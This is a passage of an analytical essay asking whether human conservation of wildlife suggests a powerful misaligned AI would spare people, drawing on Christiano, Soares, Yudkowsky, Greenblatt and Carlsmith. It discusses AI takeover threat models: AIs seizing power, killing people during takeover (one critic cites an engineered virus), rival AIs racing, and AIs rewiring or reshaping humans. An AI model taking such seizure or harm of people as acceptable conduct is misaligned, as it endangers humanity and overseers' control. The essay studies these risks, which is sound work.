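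The most damaging evidence would be agents regularly turning down resources that would help with goals they demonstrably had, and that they could take with little effort or risk and without harming anything they valued. Individuals do this in small ways. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky accepts that not everybody will pick up a $20 note in the street, but he expects that somebody would try to take a billion dollars if a market anomaly made it freely available. W is compatible with many people ignoring $20 notes, but it would be hard to maintain if many ignored billions.

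The research group AI Impacts has looked for cases on that larger scale. Its list *Incentivized technologies not pursued* includes geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), which the group values at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. But its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which collects such cases, looks for actors who held back because of harms that wouldn't directly affect them, such as risks to other people. These actors gave something up for the sake of something else they cared about, as W would lead us to expect.

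Some of the temptations were also expensive or risky. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws on case studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. People had obvious reasons to be nervous about all three. There is no equally obvious example in human history of a whole country or industry turning down something cheap, safe and useful when nobody was worried about the consequences.

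### Preferences that nobody has tested

Humans have had many chances to take particular forests, but never the chance to take everything. Yudkowsky argues that we can't validly infer that an entity wouldn't want to use an option it has never had. An entity with no power over most of the universe may never have imagined what it would do there. He accepts that some people wouldn't use a magic button that let them take over the world, but he expects there are fewer of them than there are people who seem unambitious now.

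When people had the chance to cut down a chimpanzee forest and didn't, that is still evidence about how they choose, but we can infer less from it about an agent with far greater power. Under the sparing rule, an agent's choice depends on what it stands to gain and lose, and we have only seen how people choose under today's conditions. Americans each spend only a few dollars a year on endangered species, and we don't know how many of those species they would keep if using their habitat became a hundred times more profitable.

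But we also can't infer that people are secretly greedy. Someone who could have everything else might see no need to touch the last forests, or might spend a fortune on restoring the lost ones. Yudkowsky needs other evidence to show that people would take more, and his main evidence is humanity's long history of spreading across land and solving hard problems. That is a reasonable argument, but it relies on the behavior of people who never had the chance to have everything else.

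### Richer people and other people's forests

Wealth gives us a partial test, since rich people have more options than poor ones. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, pooled 735 survey estimates from 396 studies of what people would pay for benefits from nature, such as clean air, beautiful landscapes and biodiversity. Respondents with 1 percent more income would pay about 0.59 percent more for these benefits overall, and 0.77 percent more for biodiversity.

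Using the biodiversity figure, a household that would pay $40 a year to protect a forest would pay about $68 if its income doubled, which is a smaller share of its income. Whether the forest would be safer depends on how the gain from clearing it changes. People who become twice as rich don't eat twice as much, so another wheat field may be worth little more to them. But they may also want a second home there, which could increase the gain from clearing the forest.

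The richest respondents might be different. In the quarter of estimates with the highest incomes, willingness to pay rose by 1.91 percent for each 1 percent of income, so doubling a household's income would nearly quadruple what it would pay. If this continued, a much richer humanity would be far more generous to wildlife than people are today. But the result is shaky. It comes from 183 estimates, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 3. When Drupp and colleagues split the data into a richer and a poorer half, the figures were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.68. The relationship also varied by region, from 0.28 in Asia to 0.82 in Europe. They compared different people in different places, which may not show how the same people would change as they got richer. They also acknowledge that people may not pay what they promise in surveys.

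What people do as their countries get richer is harder to interpret. Clase's *Trading Extinction?* reports an estimate by Princeton researchers that habitat loss has driven about 131 bird species extinct since 1500. In developed countries the extinction rate peaked in 1900 and has fallen since, while in developing countries it has risen. This might mean that people become kinder to birds once they have the money to do so.

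Developed countries may also have moved some of the damage elsewhere. *Global biodiversity loss from outsourced deforestation* (2025) traces products that 24 developed countries consumed between 2001 and 2015 to the forests cleared to produce them. On average, the countries caused more than 15 times as much biodiversity loss abroad as at home, according to Scimex's *How 'outsourcing' deforestation affects the world's biodiversity*.

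That ratio can be high even if rich countries cause only a modest share of the clearing elsewhere, because forests in many of them are growing back, which keeps the loss at home small. Our World in Data's *Do rich countries import deforestation from overseas?* (2021) estimates that demand from rich countries drives only about 12 percent of deforestation. So outsourcing makes rich countries look more restrained than they are, but it doesn't explain most of the world's deforestation.

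The Princeton researchers also modelled how trade changes the pattern of extinctions, in *Trajectories of biodiversity loss and extinction from trade globalization* (2025). They find that land use is now driving birds extinct slightly more slowly worldwide, but that extinctions could surge again as clearing shifts between regions. Sudden export demand can do a lot of damage in a small area. Expanding cropland in one part of north-eastern Brazil has wiped out four bird species in the past 25 years.

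Present behaviour could therefore mislead us in either direction. If people come to value wildlife more as they get richer, they will eventually conserve more than they do now. But rich countries may be able to protect their own forests only because other countries clear land to grow food for them. Humanity as a whole cannot import its food, so in that case present behaviour overstates human restraint.

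### One species, many cases

Humans have spared thousands of species, but these cases are not independent evidence. The same law, backed by the same public, protects the spotted owl, the woodpecker and the desert tortoise, so once we know that Americans will pay to save the owl, we learn much less from their protection of the tortoise.

Statisticians have a standard correction for clustered samples. If *n* cases have a correlation of *r* with one another, they provide about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases. With a correlation of only 0.1, two thousand spared species would provide about as much information as ten independent cases, and so would twenty thousand. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be tiny, because humans share so much of their biology and history.

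The spread of early humans from one region to the next may be the nearest thing to repeated trials. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* examines large animals whose species survive today, and associates their falling numbers around the end of the last ice age with the expansion of *Homo sapiens*, not with climate change. Local conditions can't easily explain declines that happened across the world. But the people who arrived in each place had much the same appetites, so these trials tested only humans, not capable agents in general.

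The same caution applies to evidence of greed, because millions of cleared hectares aren't millions of independent trials either. This is why the worked example counted all the conservation as one observation and all the clearing as another. More examples of either kind of human behaviour would do little to help us decide between W and N. We would need agents whose values had a different origin, or arguments that don't rely on any particular species, such as Gallow's attempt to work out what an agent with randomly chosen desires would do.

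## Whether artificial agents would care a little, and what that would cost them

Even if human conservation does not refute instrumental convergence, it shows that a species can dominate its planet and still care slightly about creatures that have no power over it. How much a powerful AI would need to care about people to leave them alive depends on what it would have to give up to do so. If it would have to give up almost nothing, even very slight care would be enough.

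This is the strongest remaining version of the argument from conservation, and it relies on a much weaker feeling than Musk's gladness that chimpanzees exist.

### A millionth for the weak

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the case in 2023, in an exchange with Soares. He was interested in whether an agent gives any weight to what weak agents want, whichever weak agents happen to exist. He called this kindness, for want of a better word. Soares prefers *pseudokindness*, because he thinks the ordinary word carries too much baggage. Christiano measures it by the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping the weak get what they want. His argument has four steps:

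1. Humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on the preferences of weak agents.
2. There is almost no selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness.
3. A mind with many varied preferences has many chances to end up with a kind one.
4. We have seen one very capable kind of mind, and it is kind to this degree. That is better evidence than speculation about what minds are usually like.

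Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90 percent sure that a powerful AI would give the weak less than a trillionth of its resources. That would make it at least a million times less kind than humans, and he could not see what justified such confidence.

Step 1 looks safe, although conservation is imperfect evidence for it. American agencies spend about $3.50 per person each year on endangered species, which is 70 millionths of a $50,000 annual income. Even half of that would be well over a millionth. But the money keeps species in existence, which is different from giving individual animals what they want. People also spend far more on raising animals for slaughter than on protecting them. Christiano replies that people kill cows for a substantial benefit and would not do it for an arbitrarily small one. His claim covers only cases where kindness takes almost no resources. A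 trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thinks people would pay more than that to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

Step 2 is plausible too, but it depends on how much is given away. A tendency to give a tenth of one's food to strangers might well die out, but a tendency to give a millionth would make almost no difference to anyone's survival, so selection would do little to remove or favour it. Christiano concludes that the answer depends on quirks in how minds develop, which selection can't settle.

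Step 3 depends on how closely an agent's preferences are linked. Suppose a mind has 1,000 preferences, each with one chance in 1,000 of being kind. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is kind is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. If either all of them are kind or none are, the chance is only 0.1 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that an AI would pick up preferences as freely as people do. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they predict that some reader of their parable about aliens who care how many stones are in a nest will carry forty-one stones indoors to prove a point. They suspect that this readiness to care about any passing idea is peculiar to humans, perhaps connected with peer pressure and our tribal past.

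### One success in one trial

Step 4 raises an old problem in probability, which is how much to conclude from a single case. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule: after *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success next time is

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If we count humans as one success in one trial, the probability that the next very capable kind of mind will also care slightly about the weak is 2/3.

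The rule works as though, before looking at humans, we had already seen one kind mind and one unkind mind. Someone who thinks kindness is rare could start with different imaginary minds and apply the same arithmetic:

| Imaginary minds seen beforehand | Probability before looking at humans | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kind, 1 unkind | 50% | 67% |
| 1 kind, 9 unkind | 10% | 18% |
| 1 kind, 99 unkind | 1% | 2% |
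| 0.01 kind, 0.99 unkind | 1% | about 50% |

The last two rows both start at 1 percent but end far apart. The third row describes someone who is confident that about one kind of mind in a hundred cares. The fourth describes someone who suspects that either nearly all kinds care or hardly any do, and who leans heavily towards hardly any. Finding one species that cares barely changes the first person's estimate, but it is strong evidence against the second person's view that hardly any minds care.

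So the dispute is largely about how confident anyone should be in their opinions about minds in general. Christiano thinks such opinions are poorly grounded guesses. Soares, trying to restate Christiano's position, suggested that one might start at about 50 percent and drop to 10 percent after hearing how peculiar humans are, but could not reasonably drop to 0.1 percent. Laplace's rule also assumes that the next mind comes from the same pool as the last one, but an AI might come from a different pool.

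Another objection is that humans chose to ask about kindness because they are kind themselves. Any species might pick out its own quirks in this way and suppose that other minds share them. Christiano accepts that expecting AI to like art would be this kind of mistake, since we only thought to ask about art because we like it. But he thinks kindness is different, because any evolved species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it. Even an unkind species would ask this, and it would not find kindness when it looked at itself.

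This seems right, since people don't have to be kind to care whether they are about to die. But Christiano answers only the broad question of whether an AI would care, and Soares objects that many forms of care would still be terrible for the people receiving them.

### An accident of primate history

Yudkowsky thinks humans became kind through a series of accidents that are very unlikely to happen again in a machine. He and Soares describe several in *Human Values Are Contingent* (2025), another page in the supplement. Our ancestors needed to predict one another, and each could use its own brain as a model of the others'. They evolved to imagine being somebody else, but what they imagined was never fully separate from their own feelings. This may be why people wince when they see a stranger drop a rock on a toe. An AI has no human body and starts without anything like a human brain, so it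 has to learn about people as something unlike itself.

Early humans also weren't clever enough to track exactly who was related to whom, so family feeling, friendship and romantic love blurred into a general goodwill. Aliens who could track kinship exactly might feel warmth only in proportion to shared ancestry, and none for outsiders. Accidents of human culture also played a part. Yudkowsky and Soares think the Christian belief that God made all people was important in ending most slavery, and they doubt that humanity was bound to end it without that belief. They would be sad but not shocked if only 1 percent of alien species cared about outsiders. They think an AI trained to solve problems and predict human text is much less likely to care than an alien is.

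Christiano had already replied to an earlier version of this argument, in which Yudkowsky listed about ten such accidents. How unusual human kindness is depends on how the accidents combine. Suppose there were exactly ten, each with an even chance of turning out as it did. If kindness needed all ten, one species in 1,024 would be kind, but if any one were enough, all but one in 1,024 would be. Christiano thinks the accidents simply add up, each pushing humans a little towards kindness, and that other species would have accidents of their own. The effects of many independent accidents tend to average out, which makes it less likely that humans are extreme. He says it would be easier to believe that humans were very unusual if kindness had a single cause.

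Neither side has shown how the causes combine. How people treat animals slightly favours Christiano, because some people care about a tortoise even though they know it is not a relative, an ally or a fellow Christian. But a feeling that extends to many kinds of creature can still have a rare origin.

AI systems also have a history that might make them kind. Developers train them on the writing of people who are often kind, and reward them for treating users well. Whether current models have acquired kind values is a question for tests. Yudkowsky expects this sort of training to go wrong as evolution did, when selection favored ancestors who ate rich food and had children, but produced humans who invented ice cream and condoms. Christiano finds this inconsistent, because Yudkowsky himself holds that weaker pressures of the same general kind gave humans a kindness that lasted after their circumstances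 changed completely. Yudkowsky therefore needs to explain why kindness would not last in an AI.

### Training that does not stop

Christiano found one argument against his view compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while our ancestors were fairly stupid. He thinks that if evolution had kept shaping those motives as our ancestors became clever, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as it becomes more capable.

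He accepts that if developers train an AI for long enough on tasks where kindness is a serious handicap, the AI will lose it. But he doubts that the argument works unless kindness puts an AI at a disadvantage in training. Being unkind would do little to help a system that answers customers' questions, but it might greatly help one that learns by playing war games. Training may also exert little pressure to remove very slight care, because an AI that gave people a billionth of its resources would almost never act differently in training from one that gave them nothing. For the same reason, training may exert little pressure to create such care.

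An AI that started out with some kindness might also lose it later, as it became smarter and changed itself, Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* In a related argument to Christiano in 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, compared kindness towards existing creatures to an ancient farmer's devotion to the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people neglect those spirits because they no longer think the idea refers to anything real, not because they have become heartless. An AI that thought for long enough might likewise decide that "existing weak agents" was a confused category, and direct its kindness towards minds that did not exist yet.

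One answer to Habryka is that an AI that cared about people would notice if its thinking was leading towards their destruction, and would steer away. Christiano also doubts that humans would give up 99 percent of their kindness towards existing creatures if they thought about it for a very long time, though nobody has tested this on people or machines.

A population of AIs could become less kind even if no individual AI changed. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), the LessWrong writer Raemon imagines a fairly hopeful future in which the first superintelligent AIs are somewhat nice and agree to protect the Earth. But digital minds can copy themselves, and some lineages will be keener than others to seize resources. Once the AIs have used up the spare matter in the solar system, the greedier lineages will outgrow the rest. Raemon guesses that most biological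 humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years.

The disadvantage of slight kindness could not by itself bring this about so quickly. Suppose a kind lineage grows a billionth more slowly in each generation than an unkind rival. Its size relative to the rival would take about 693 million generations to halve. Even with a new generation every hour, that is about 79,000 years. Raemon's timetable therefore holds only if the kind lineages have some bigger disadvantage, such as a general reluctance to take things from anyone.

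The AIs might also prevent the change. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even a minimal regard for humanity could last indefinitely if AIs are competent and coordinated enough to stop values from drifting among their descendants. Raemon agrees that superintelligent AIs could probably coordinate in this way, but they would have to do it while the AIs that cared about humanity were still in charge.

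### Seventy-seven dollars

All of this matters only because sparing people might be so cheap. Sunlight is the standard example. The Earth has a radius *R* of about 6.4 million metres and is a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that it intercepts is

π*R*² / 4π*d*² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for the Earth and lose only that much of its income.

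Some optimists infer that the AI would leave the gap. In his essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky replies that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he can afford it. He has far too many other uses for the money. Even if he spent his fortune at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion payments, and you would probably not receive one.

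Yudkowsky says that Arnault could spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he does depends almost entirely on his wanting to and very little on the size of his fortune. Under the sparing rule, an indifferent agent that has no use for people and can easily remove them will take Earth's sunlight, because even a billionth of the Sun's output is worth more to it than nothing.

For an agent that cares slightly about people, it matters a great deal that keeping them alive would take so few resources. If it would give up a millionth of its resources to do so, it will easily give up a two-billionth. Yudkowsky's comparison is therefore a good answer to anyone who relies only on how little is needed, but it does not answer Christiano, who also argues that some care is likely. Yudkowsky says that if developers could make a superintelligence care about people, they would not need the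 solar system to be large. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone could be kept alive on 800 gigawatts, only a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), thinks AIs that kept people alive would lose more from delay than from giving up sunlight. If they built factories as fast as they could, they might boil the oceans, so they would have to slow down for long enough to move people into shelters or keep the Earth habitable. He expects this to delay them by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. Because the universe is expanding, a delay would put some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but he estimates the loss at well under a billionth of everything the AIs could eventually use.

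### A share or a fixed amount

One critic of Greenblatt's notes pointed out in 2025 that if saving the Earth means giving up one galaxy, an AI loses about a hundred billion stars, even if a billion other galaxies are available. An AI that cared slightly about people might still prefer the galaxy. The critic compared this AI to a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents. Unless the shopper wants variety, they will fill the bag with peaches rather than make 1 percent of it apples.

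Another reader of the notes gave the example of an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it can use. It would lose as much value by killing 8 billion people as by giving up 8 million stars. It would therefore give up a solar system to save humanity, but not a galaxy, which would be worth over 12,000 times as much to it as everyone alive.

Greenblatt replied that by care he meant a willingness to give up a small *share* of resources for people, however rich the AI became. He agreed that an AI that cared only about how the universe's matter was finally arranged would have no reason to spare anyone. But he thought the kind of care he described was fairly natural, because even people with rather utilitarian views would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

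Human spending on nature falls somewhere between a fixed amount and a fixed share, since richer people in the surveys that Drupp and colleagues pooled were willing to pay more for biodiversity but a smaller share of their income. If that pattern continued until someone was a billion times richer, a share of 70 millionths would fall to about 0.6 millionths, still 600 times a billionth. This figure deserves little weight, because it extrapolates far beyond the range of incomes in the surveys. But the share people give could shrink a great deal and still exceed the billionth needed.

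### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt used these considerations to forecast how many people would die if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative, but he shows how he reached his numbers.

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion, where slight care should help most. He thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive, and an 80 percent chance that a small motivation would be enough. Multiplying these gives a chance of around 70 percent that the motivation exists and suffices. He then raises this estimate a little, because he sees perhaps a 30 percent chance that the AIs would be motivated strongly enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, and because some AIs might not want to expand quickly.

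Redwood Research's notes also cover two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | a 25% chance that a large share of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AIs that want to kill people, or change them beyond recognition | 4% | an 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die on average |

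The chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to 25. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die, which adds roughly another 25 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, for a total of about half. Christiano's estimate in 2023 was similar, about a 50 percent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions.

Human conservation supports only the part of this forecast that rests on the AIs' own kindness. Greenblatt relies more on the possibility that distant civilisations would compensate the AIs for keeping people alive. He puts the chance that the AIs would be kind enough by themselves at roughly 50 percent. Allowing for a 20 percent chance that slight kindness would not suffice, the AIs' own kindness would protect people from industrial expansion about 40 percent of the time.

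Other people's estimates are much lower. The reader who supplied the numbers about stars put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for *any* reason, at no more than 10 to 15 percent, and the chance that they would come to care through training at only about 1 percent. This reader thinks developers could make an AI care about people for their own sake only if alignment work went very well, in which case there would probably have been no takeover.

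This is a real selection effect. If half of all powerful AIs cared about people, and those AIs were half as likely as the others to seize power, only a third of the AIs that seized power would care. But the effect should be weaker for very slight care, since an AI that gave people a billionth of its concern would have almost as much reason to seize power as one that gave them none. Christiano also points out that kindness evolved in humans without anyone trying to produce it, so at least one process has produced it without success at anything like alignment.

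### When slight care is not enough

The estimate that keeping humans alive would take a billionth of an AI's resources holds only for a patient AI that has no rivals and has already taken control. Greenblatt lists several cases in which people might die even if an AI cares slightly about them.

An impatient AI that cared mainly about the next few years would lose several percent of everything it wanted by delaying a month, far more than slight care would justify. Greenblatt notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, since much of what it valued might be gone by the time it won, and more reason to accept a deal with people.

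A delay might be too risky for an AI that has rivals. If two AIs are racing to build factories and one stops to protect people, it could fall behind and lose a large part of its future to the other. In 2023 Christiano thought conflict of this kind was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after an AI takeover. The AIs would lose almost nothing if they all slowed down together, so an agreement would solve the problem if they could make one and trust each other to keep it.

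An AI that cared a little might also never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never do a good job of pursuing tiny priorities that take few resources and are unrelated to their other work. Many people would happily give a dollar to save an obscure beetle but never do. Greenblatt thinks AIs that were rebuilding the whole planet might be better placed to act on small preferences, and that they would be unlikely to neglect this one.

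Caring slightly about people would do little to stop an AI from killing them during a takeover. An AI that wasn't sure of winning might find that killing people improved its chances by several percent, and devoting a billionth of its concern to them would not outweigh that. One critic of Greenblatt's notes considers this by far the most likely route to extinction, since an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and could remove most of these threats with an engineered virus. Greenblatt answers that coups usually kill only a small part of a country's population, and that avoiding bloodshed often suits the plotters. The critic reasonably objects that coup leaders generally need people to rule over, whereas an AI with enough robots would not.

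Another critic, writing in 2026, thinks Greenblatt's forecast gives too much probability to outcomes in which a large part of humanity dies and the rest survives. The critic argues that people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, and that either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are severe enough to kill some passengers but mild enough to spare the rest. The critic expects an AI takeover to kill about 89 percent of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50 percent.

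That argument depends on people remaining a threat. Christiano thinks a very powerful AI could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make it extremely unlikely that humanity would ever seriously inconvenience it. Even stationing several AI guards beside every person would take a negligible share of its resources. A weaker AI couldn't do this, and might have to choose between killing people and risking defeat. If Christiano is right, the AIs most likely to kill people despite caring about them slightly are those that can beat humanity in a war but can't yet guard it with so few resources.

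## What it would mean for humans to be conserved

Suppose a powerful AI does care about people, can spare the resources to keep them, and values them in much the same way as humans value nature. That might be good for the human species. To see what it could mean for the individual people alive at the time, we can look at what happens to the animals that humans want to keep.

### Pandas, frogs and botflies

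Yudkowsky and Soares consider this possibility in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mostly expect an AI to want strange things that have nothing to do with preservation. But they argue that even an AI with a humanlike urge to preserve the world it came from probably wouldn't give people a good future, because the human urge interacts with everything else humans like and dislike.

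The urge to conserve other species favours appealing animals such as pandas, while the gastric-brooding frog died out with little public notice. People would also change some of what they preserve if they could. Botflies and jewel wasps leave their young to feed on living animals, and the larvae eat their way out. Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether people with perfect technology would keep these insects as they are. People might at least anaesthetise the victims, or get the insects to lay their eggs in plants instead. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might find some human states of mind abhorrent. It might breed people who have no music or never feel lonely, or make changes that nobody can predict.

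American spending on endangered species supports the point about selectivity. But humans are unlikely to be as obscure as the frog to an AI trained on their writing. An AI's attention could be worse for humans than its neglect. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt says one reason an AI might come to want something specific from humans is that they are prominent in its training. One of his examples, which he thinks unlikely, is an AI that rewires everybody's brain to approve of it.

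The parasites are weaker evidence of what an AI would change about people. People want to alter botflies because of what botflies do to other animals, not because they disapprove of the flies' inner lives. An AI with the same motive would care more about how people treat animals, as in slaughterhouses, than about things like their music. It might still change people a great deal, though perhaps for reasons that some of them would accept.

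### How to save a condor

Conservationists mostly try to save kinds of animals rather than individuals. Soulé's *What is Conservation Biology?* describes the field as the biology of species, communities and ecosystems that people or other forces have disturbed. *Individuals Matter* (2022), an article about zoos, observes that traditional conservation ethics tends to rank species and ecosystems above individual animals. Conservationists therefore sometimes kill or confine animals.

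The California condor, a vulture, is a famous example. *Status of the California Condor* reports that only 22 were left in 1982. Condors eat dead animals, including ones that hunters have shot, and lead from the bullets poisons them. American officials decided to capture every condor still in the wild. Knowable Magazine's *Return of the California condor* recounts that they caught the last one on 19 April 1987, which made the species extinct in the wild.

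Zookeepers then took away each pair's first egg so that the pair would lay a second, and took that one too, leaving the parents to raise a third. They fed chicks with puppets shaped like condors' heads to keep the chicks from becoming attached to humans. Geneticists help decide which birds should breed together, to avoid inbreeding and to keep apart carriers of a disease that kills embryos. After a release, field workers track the birds by satellite and radio. One field worker, Juan Vargas Velasco, climbs down cliffs to examine chicks while their parents attack him.

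The programme has worked. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026) counts 607 condors, 392 in the wild and 215 in captivity, where 54 pairs are breeding. The wild flocks still can't sustain themselves. In 2025 they produced 16 chicks that lived long enough to fly, but 22 free-flying birds died. Without the 46 condors the programme released that year, the flocks would have shrunk.

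Most of the condors alive today would never have hatched if people had left the species alone. But nobody could ask the last wild condors whether they would rather stay in the wild and risk lead poisoning. Some critics objected at the time that the condor was a hopeless cause and the money could do more good elsewhere.

Saving a species can require keeping very few of its members alive. The 1996 recovery plan lets officials move the condor from "endangered" to "threatened" once there are two wild populations and a captive one, each with at least 150 birds, for a total of at least 450. An AI that applied the same standard to humans could let everyone die except 450 people, about one in every 18 million, and still class humanity as threatened rather than endangered. So it matters that Greenblatt estimates the share of people who would die as well as the chance of extinction.

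Caring about individuals doesn't guarantee the survival of a species either. One reader commenting on Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* says they would spend a large part of their resources to end factory farming. They like chickens and wish them well, but would not mind a future without any. An AI with this attitude might treat every living person kindly and see no reason for more to be born.

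Some conservationists put individuals first. Supporters of "compassionate conservation" oppose deliberately harming animals, even to save a species. *Consequences Matter* (2019) replies that a ban on such harm would seriously hamper conservation and wouldn't always make individual animals better off. *Clarifying ethical stances in conservation* (2025) still lists the dispute as unresolved. So an AI that valued humans the way humans value nature could either protect each person or sacrifice many people for the species. Conservationists have traditionally been more willing to sacrifice individuals.

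### Granting wishes to the weak

Christiano's argument about slight kindness largely avoids the condor problem, because he was describing care for what existing creatures want. He thinks, for example, that people like how cows look but also care a little about whether actual cows get what cows want. If people only liked the look of cows, they might be happier with some improved cow-shaped object.

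Soares replied that an AI could satisfy the preferences of weak creatures in many ways. It might grant people's wishes, and perhaps only the most careful wishers would survive unharmed. It might go by what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want, or what they would want after much thought. An AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares thinks that humans take one peculiar approach, that an AI would probably take another, and that most of the alternatives would leave people dead or unrecognisable.

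He also doubts that humans themselves are pseudokind. He might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the fish in the world, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become wiser beings who understood friendship. If humans met a young alien civilisation, he expects they would teach it about friendship too, instead of just giving it what it wanted.

Christiano answered that when ordinary people try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate it, they try something else. He granted that some utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible, might continue anyway, but he considers them unusual. He asked Soares to imagine a weaker species that can speak clearly and is waiting for humans to arrive, with some members afraid that the humans will transform them in a way as bad as death. Christiano thinks this fear would be mistaken, because people who respect a creature's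 preferences usually respect its wish to run its own life.

Soares was more worried about creatures that never object. They might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up as something they would have rejected at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies and the power to commit to them permanently. Another participant pointed out that a helper who feared doing this kind of damage could simply leave the creatures alone. That's a good answer if the helper sees the danger and cares about it, but Soares doubts that an AI would care in that way.

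The exchange changed his mind a little. He still thought a misaligned AI would most likely kill everyone, but he moved towards the view that it might keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred. He thought Christiano's argument plausibly supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000.

This concession makes death less certain, but it doesn't make a good life much more likely. Another reader asked why an AI with a trace of kindness wouldn't also have a trace of cruelty, or enjoy having power over others, and thought death might be better than taking that risk. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for people that they don't want for themselves. But he thinks training gives AI systems much less reason to become spiteful than evolution gave humans.

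### Liking condors and listening to people

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between liking a certain pattern and wanting the world to contain more of it, and responding directly to what others want. An AI that turned everything into paperclips would be an example of the first. So would a strict utilitarian with enough power, Carlsmith argues, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce pleasure. As an example of the second, if some aliens don't want to die, a nice visitor takes this as a reason not to kill them, even if their civilisation is dull. The visitor needn't adopt the aliens' goals, and can refuse to tolerate torture.

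Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and store them in their garages. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but a tolerant neighbour doesn't break in and replace the paperclips with something better. Even if the sect grew rich and powerful enough to turn distant galaxies into paperclips, everyone else could be safe as long as it kept respecting their homes and lives. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste, but he thinks it would be a very different kind of wrong from killing people and taking what they have.

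Condor conservation is mostly a case of liking a pattern. People want condors to exist and to live as condors do, so they manage eggs, matings and releases. The parents that attack Vargas Velasco are objecting in the only way they can, and he examines their chick anyway. He is probably right to, since a condor can't understand what the examination is for. That reason wouldn't justify doing the same to adult humans who can understand an explanation and say no.

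Conservation is therefore a poor guide to how an agent would treat creatures that can say what they want. A closer comparison is how powerful societies have treated weaker ones that told them plainly to stop. Sometimes the powerful societies stopped, but there were also many conquests and forced conversions, so this record only partly supports Christiano.

Niceness also depends on what the stronger side thinks belongs to the weaker. Carlsmith leaves open whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and humans have mostly behaved as though they don't. An AI could respect everything it considered ours and still conclude that the Earth doesn't belong to us.

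### What ants would ask for

Telling a powerful AI what we want may not help much if we can't understand what it is able to do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow got humans to serve their interests, and writes short memoirs from those humans' point of view.

In the first memoir, humans spend their days building bridges for ants and spearing anteaters. They never develop medicine, so they can only watch when a disease wipes out colonies. In another, humans find killing anteaters so satisfying that they farm them and drop them beside the colonies to spear, sometimes acting too late. Humans who may only give advice can tell the ants where food is but can't explain an epidemic. Humans who may act only in ways that ants recognise can steer an infected ant away from its nest but can't use a drug against the fungus.

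The sixth memoir comes closest to conservation. Humans treat the ant hill as sacred and refuse to alter it. They build laboratories across Mars, spread through the galaxy, guard the Earth against meteorites and new diseases, and plan to move the planet to safety as the Sun ages. The ants are about as safe as a species could be, but they will never leave Earth, and nobody can ask them whether they would like to. In the last memoir, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides to send some of them off at close to the speed of light.

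Conitzer accepts that AI may never be as far above humans as humans are above ants. If people could follow its ideas with enough time and help, they could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He sees no reason to be confident of this, and cites quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively a century after physicists developed it.

His argument is more relevant to how an AI helps people than to whether it refrains from harming them. People can refuse to let an AI kill, cage or rewire them without understanding everything it could do for them. But if they refuse everything they don't understand, they will sometimes refuse help they need, such as a cure for a plague.

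### A kind master

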